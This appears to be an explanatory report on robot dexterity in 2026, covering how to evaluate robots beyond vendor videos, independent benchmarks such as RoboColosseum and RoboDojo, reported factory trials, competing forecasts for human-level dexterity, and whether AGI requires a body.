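A robot with a much better reasoning model would plan better. It could work out that sliding a flat book partly over the edge of a table would make it easier to grip, or notice that a towel is still folded the wrong way and start again. It would also need less help with instructions. A researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* said that an early air-fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, and that after half an hour of rewording the instructions it succeeded 95% of the time. A strong language model could probably have found the better wording itself.

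In September 2025, Google DeepMind split the work this way between two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans the task, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 turns each step into movement. Holson doubts that planning was ever the main obstacle. He told Scientific American that listing the steps for making tea is easy, and that picking up the teapot and filling it is the hard part.

Reasoning is also too slow for some of what hands do. A glass that slips from a robot's fingers falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A model that writes a chain of thought for two seconds will react too late to catch it. Quick reactions have to come from a small, fast network that has already learned them, or from the springiness of the fingers.

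Reasoning alone cannot give a model a measurement that nobody has taken. The model may correctly state that wet glass is slippery, but a robot with worn rubber fingertips has to touch a particular glass to find out how hard to squeeze it.

The indirect effects could be larger. If Erdil is right that the brain's advantage lies in how it learns, AI systems that are good at research might find a learning method that needs far fewer demonstrations, which would make most of the data gap irrelevant. They could also write better simulators or design stronger fingers, but someone would still have to build the fingers and test them until they broke. At one grip every two seconds, a million grips take 23 days, and a hand that fails on the last day has to be redesigned and tested again.

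## Testing robots at physical work

Companies usually introduce their robots with videos, which can leave out most of what a buyer needs to know. A wholesaler who wants a robot to pack crates should test it in their own building, with their own goods. The test should measure how well the robot handles unfamiliar objects and rooms, how often it succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, and how many times an hour someone has to step in. The tester also has to make sure that nobody is controlling the robot remotely.

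### What a video can hide

Makers can film a robot in the room where it trained, with the same towels and lighting, where it is likely to perform better than it would elsewhere. On the simulated benchmark *X2Real* (2026), for example, the designers' own policy had a success rate of 53.9% when conditions resembled its training and 34.3% when they did not.

A tester cannot try every condition. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position, the wording of the instruction, the robot's starting position, the objects' starting positions and table height among the things that vary in real use. Four settings for each of these five give 1,024 combinations. The paper's method uses the results so far to choose the most informative combination to try next. A buyer can do something similar by changing one condition at a time, then using most of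 the remaining attempts to test whichever change hurt performance most.

Hidden teleoperation is harder to rule out. Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project* reported in January 2026 that engineers often controlled Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, remotely at public appearances. The German stock-market article *Tesla Aktie* reported that an Optimus fell backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, and that its hand movements as it fell made people suspect remote control. Cutting the network connection is not always a fair test, because some robots send camera images to a model on a distant server. The tester can instead ask the maker who can send commands to the robot, and sit with those people during the trial.

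Viewers also learn little about a robot's success rate from a video. If a robot succeeds one time in five, a crew that films ten attempts has about an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Makers can speed up the footage too, so the tester needs to time the robot with a stopwatch and compare it with a person doing the same job nearby.

A cut in the film can hide someone untangling a towel or putting a dropped part back. The tester should count every time a person touches the robot, its controls or the objects it is working on, and record how long each intervention takes. The tester should also count days when the robot is away. The Chinese outlet 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reported that a group of humanoids training at a factory owned by the carmaker Zeekr had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. The reporter asked several manufacturers for permission to watch their robots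 at work, and all declined, usually because the robots were back in the lab.

### What 99% means over a shift

A robot that makes 500 grasps in an eight-hour shift, or about one a minute, fails about five times a shift if 99% of its grasps succeed and about once every two shifts if 99.9% do.

| Success rate per grasp | Failures with one robot | Failures with ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 a shift | 100 a shift |
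| 99% | 5 a shift | 50 a shift |
| 99.9% | 1 every two shifts | 5 a shift |
| 99.99% | 1 every 20 shifts | 1 every two shifts |

The time lost to a robot's failure in a warehouse depends on what happens next. If the robot notices that it has missed a box and tries again, it loses a few seconds. If it drops a case of bottles, someone has to clear up the glass and restart the robot. At ten minutes each, five such accidents take 50 minutes of a person's shift. Failures are worse if the robot feeds a production line, because a three-minute stop on a line with 20 workers wastes an hour of labour.

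A home robot makes fewer grasps, but its failures can do more harm. A robot that puts away 50 dishes a day would drop or misplace one every two days if 99% of its grasps succeeded, and one about every three weeks at 99.9%. Nobody is on duty to deal with a failure, and the object may be a hot pan. The robot can also fall on someone. Rodney Brooks, quoted in Scientific American, advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is impossible in most kitchens.

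Testers cannot distinguish these success rates from a short demonstration. A robot that succeeds 89% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 25 times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts, or six full shifts, without a failure.

### Independent tests in 2026

The largest recent test ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026 in homes, offices, libraries, food courts, factories and other real sites. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of trial. In the open trials, a paid evaluator makes up a task with whatever objects are nearby. Two systems then attempt it in turn, on the same robot with everything in the same place, and the evaluator does not know which system is which. The team ran 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

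No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which included stacking, opening things and handling cloth. Evaluators rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. Systems completed 30.7% of the tasks rated 1 to 4, but 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10.

In the other kind of trial, developers first trained each policy on 100 recorded demonstrations of a task, made with the same robot at the place where the test would happen. There were five tasks for each robot and 25 attempts at each task. The results were much better, except on the humanoid:

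| Robot | Best policy's average success |
|---|---|
| YAM, with two arms | 93.6% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% |
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82.4% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% |

The tasks differed from those in the open trials, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap between 13% and 93.6%. But the pattern fits a system that learns narrow skills fairly easily and carries little over to new situations. Even a 93.6% success rate means about one failure in every 16 attempts. On the humanoid, policies got between 13% and 23% of the way through the tasks on average.

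The failures also varied by task. On the Franka arm, the policy LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. Another policy, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of attempts. Watching either policy only on the task it did well would give a misleading impression of its ability. On the two-armed robot, evaluators stopped one policy after a single attempt at the drawer because of safety concerns.

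Three general-purpose language models also took part in the open trials. In 901 direct comparisons with specialised robot policies, the language model got further with the task 394 times, the policy got further 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 to 12 percentage points more progress than the policies, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. This is some of the best evidence that general ability carries over to physical work, though the policies usually fail, so they are not hard to beat.

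In a test from July, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *RoboDojo*) gave each of ten policies ten attempts at each of 18 real tasks on two-armed robots. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. People who controlled the same robots remotely succeeded every time, including at inserting a charger, which no policy ever managed. The grippers were therefore good enough for these tasks, and the policies failed because they controlled them poorly. However, the human operators were experts with more than 1,500 hours of practice each, and they had helped to record the training data.

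Neither test included the newest models that robot companies keep private, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.7, so the results probably understate what the best robots can do. Anyone can download most of the policies tested. The Allen Institute for AI, which has researchers on the RoboColosseum team, developed MolmoAct2.

Rankings of robot policies are not very stable either. In RoboColosseum, a policy's rank on one robot was a poor predictor of its rank on another. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced blind paired trials across many laboratories, with volunteers as evaluators. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams then volunteered to judge policies but often failed to finish the comparisons they were given. The leaderboard now flags policies that have few results. RoboColosseum avoided this problem by hiring up to 30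 full-time operators, which few research groups can afford.

### Contests outside the laboratory

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included work as well as sport. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a hotel event in which each robot had 30 minutes to take luggage to a room, restock towels and water, remove the dirty linen and make the bed. In a household event, robots from 38 teams tidied a living room, folded clothes and did the laundry. During the chores, a voice told each robot that a parcel had arrived, and the robot had to stop, bring it in and then resume its work. This is a good test because people interrupt each other all the time, and a film of a robot doing a single chore doesn't show how it handles interruptions.

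In the household event, the judges treated a run as remotely controlled if a person intervened at all, and halved its score. This discourages hidden help, but it can still reward a skilled operator. An autonomous robot that earned 120 of the 300 points would lose to a remotely controlled one that earned 260, whose score would be halved to 130. A buyer should keep autonomous and remotely controlled results separate.

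The firefighting event took place at a real fire station. Robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous substances, shut three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Only three of the 12 teams that competed on the day finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise things. One of the three finishers was noticeably slower than a firefighter and needed two tries to aim the extinguisher.

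Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports that the robot record for the 100-metre sprint fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds, faster than any person has run it. Progress in running is a poor guide to when a robot will be able to make a bed, because simulation helps train robots' hands much less than their legs.

### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

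Most humanoid robots in factories are still in trials, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The figures below come from Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). No outside evaluator has confirmed any of these figures.

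| Robot and workplace | Job | Result | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts for welding | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months | The companies |
| 15 Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings | Loading and unloading parts | 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours over a year, with more than 98% success | Not stated |
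| Aitu robots in Chinese clothing factories | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one type of fabric | The maker |
| PIABOT G2 at a Chinese electronics company | Factory tasks in a single trial | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | The maker |

Figure 02 loaded about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. It did only this job for the whole trial, in an area prepared for it. Centrum.cz points out that carmakers rarely publish a robot's time next to a person's, so the numbers are better evidence of the robot's endurance than of its speed. Its successor, Figure 03, arrived at the same plant in June 2026 to do a considerably harder job, taking jumbled parts out of large containers and arranging them on trolleys in the right order.

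At ZhaoFeng, a humanoid robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker takes about 15 seconds, and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. At about 40% of a person's speed, the humanoid does about 3.2 hours of a person's work in an eight-hour shift. The company uses humanoids because some production lines change products too often for a fixed arm.

How much labour the robots save depends on how much help they need. A person would have loaded the 60,000 parts in about 250 hours. At 98% success, the robots would have failed about 1,200 times. If a worker spent one minute on each failure, that would take 20 hours, and the robots would have saved about 230 hours of work. At ten minutes each, it would take 200 hours, and they would have saved only about 50. City News Service does not report how long people spent on failures. The 1,000 hours are also probably the total for all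 15 robots, since one robot could load 60,000 parts in less time than that. If so, each robot worked for about 67 hours in a year, less than two ordinary working weeks.

Reaching 98% also took a lot of preparation. When the robots first arrived, their hands could not hold the parts steadily, and the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in the light caused problems that had not come up in the laboratory.

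Aitu's chief executive told 潮新闻 in June 2026 that the company's robot worked at 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency. At 25%, a robot running 24 hours a day would do as much work as a person does in six hours. A month later, the company told Xinhua that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, which seems possible only if it runs for most of the day with little supervision. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots could do single steps well but could not run a whole production process without people.

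PIABOT's result is the most impressive of the four. A robot that completes 2,283 tasks in a row without an error very probably has a success rate above 99.8% on that task. But this was one trial, and the company chose which trial to report. The company also says the same model taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Robots can therefore already be better suited than people to some narrow, repetitive jobs.

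The most common warehouse robots don't use hands. Amazon, which said in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots, uses many of them to carry shelves to people, who pick out the items. Humanoid robots have begun to handle parcels. In spring 2026 the American company Figure streamed live video of its robots turning parcels over and sorting them day and night, and a Chinese rival's robots did the same job in Guangzhou. A long live stream is much better evidence than an edited film, but it still shows only one task in one place.

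There is much less evidence from homes. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it planned to have its own staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. People would still be doing those chores, though an owner may be happy with the arrangement. Most robots that clean homes without such help are vacuum cleaners, which are narrow systems like Deep Blue.

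Makers often report how many robots they have shipped, which says nothing about how much work the robots do. The Chinese maker AGIBOT has proposed a better measure, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes:

effective work hours = active robots × hours worked without human control × output compared with a benchmark

Ten robots that each work alone for eight hours at 40% of the benchmark speed would score 32 hours, or four full shifts. The formula leaves out the time people spend fixing mistakes, which a buyer should subtract.

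### When will robots have human dexterity?

Elon Musk claimed that Optimus would have human-level dexterity in 2026. As of December 2026, Tesla has not published any test results that support this. Tesla started making production-quality robots in Fremont, California, in October, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that the company has not disclosed how many it has built, and that its managers still consider the hand the hardest part to get right.

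Musk's own recent statements also fall well short of the claim. In October he said that Optimus must not wear out after a month, and that much work remained before it would be really useful for open-ended tasks, according to La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* (2026). At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, he said he expected a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

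Buyers should not plan around that date, though it may still prove right. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* reports that in January 2025 Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he put the number at several hundred.

Nathan Lepora, who studies robot touch at the University of Bristol, estimates that robots are about ten years away from human-level dexterity. City News Service reports that humanoids are expected to need at least eight more years before they can weld, paint or connect wiring in car factories.

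Brooks is more pessimistic. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Besides the missing touch data, he objects that most learned policies go directly from current sensor readings to the next movement. He thinks people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Someone feeling for a key in a pocket, for example, keeps to the same plan while moving past a coin and a receipt. If he is right, a robot needs to learn the plan and the adjustments separately, and more recordings of hand movements may not be enough.

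Companies that build humanoids reply that the human shape solves much of the data problem. Figure argues that its robots' viewpoint and joints are so similar to ours that they can learn directly from ordinary video of people. It also argues that one general robot would replace millions of specialised designs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to robot makers, said in March 2025 that a solution was a few years away, not five.

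The evidence from 2026 does not settle the dispute. Aitu's estimate that a robot would pay for itself in 18 months would be strong evidence against Brooks if an outsider confirmed it, but Centrum.cz found that nobody had publicly documented a return on investment from a humanoid on a production line. In RoboColosseum, general-purpose language models did surprisingly well at controlling arms they were not built for, which suggests that progress in AI may carry over to robots faster than Brooks expects. In Brooks's favor, no policy in the same test could complete a single task on the walking humanoid.

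Some of the disagreement is about the word "humanoid". Brooks expects many robots to be called humanoids in 15 years, but he thinks they will not look much like today's humanoids or like people. Several factory robots already combine a human-like upper body with wheels. If these count as humanoids, profitable humanoids could arrive well before a profitable robot with legs and five-fingered hands.

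### Does AGI need a body?

A system could satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' definition or the DeepMind levels without being able to pick up a cup. Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter include physical work, though the charter requires only "most" valuable work.

This matters more if many jobs require manual work. In May 2023 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 152 million jobs. About 63 million, or 41%, were in food preparation, cleaning, personal care, healthcare support, farming, construction, repair, production and transport. Including nurses, surgeons, dentists and other healthcare practitioners raises the share to nearly half. These are rough estimates, since they include drivers, who need little dexterity, and exclude office workers, many of whom also have to handle things.

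If a system can do none of the work in that 41%, and "most" in the charter means more than half of all jobs, the system would have to outperform people in about 85% of the remaining jobs to qualify. If "most" refers to wages, the requirement is lower, because manual jobs pay less on average. Either way, the charter's standard is high but not impossible for an AI without a body. Such an AI could not meet the popular description, which covers every role.

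Physical tasks are usually excluded because a mind should not fail a test because of its hardware, which is reasonable for a system with no robot. But RoboDojo's human operators used the same arms as the policies, and succeeded every time by watching and moving the controls. People learn that skill, so a system that can learn whatever people can learn ought to learn it too. Testing a system and a person on the same remotely controlled robot is a fair way to separate the system's ability from the quality of the hardware. The comparison is arguably not purely mental, though, because the operators use hand-eye coordination they have practised since infancy.

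An AGI without dexterous robots could do the wholesaler's accounts, negotiate with suppliers by phone and plan the delivery routes. It could also control machines that do not need skilled hands, such as driverless vans, conveyor belts and fixed robot arms. It might redesign the work to need less dexterity, as happened when dishwashers replaced washing up by hand. It could not load an awkward mix of crates into a van, replace a leaking pipe or wash a patient.

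It could, however, direct the people who do these things. Software already tells many warehouse workers which shelf to go to next. Vedomosti describes a Hyundai plant in Singapore where robot dogs followed workers and recorded what they did, while an AI system compared the recordings with the correct procedure and raised an alarm if someone made a mistake. Samsung plans to have AI agents supervising almost fully automated factories by 2030.

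With a camera and an earpiece, an AGI could also guide a beginner through a boiler repair, telling them which valve to close and what to check before opening the casing. The beginner would provide the touch and the strength. This would work best where the hard part is knowing what to do. It would help much less with plastering a ceiling or stitching an artery, where people understand the instructions long before they can carry them out.

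This arrangement could lower wages in a trade without reducing the number of workers, because an experienced repairer's knowledge would be worth less if any careful beginner could get it from the AGI. The number of workers would still limit how much work gets done. If half the time of a repair visit goes to handwork that the AGI cannot speed up, the same workers can make at most twice as many visits.
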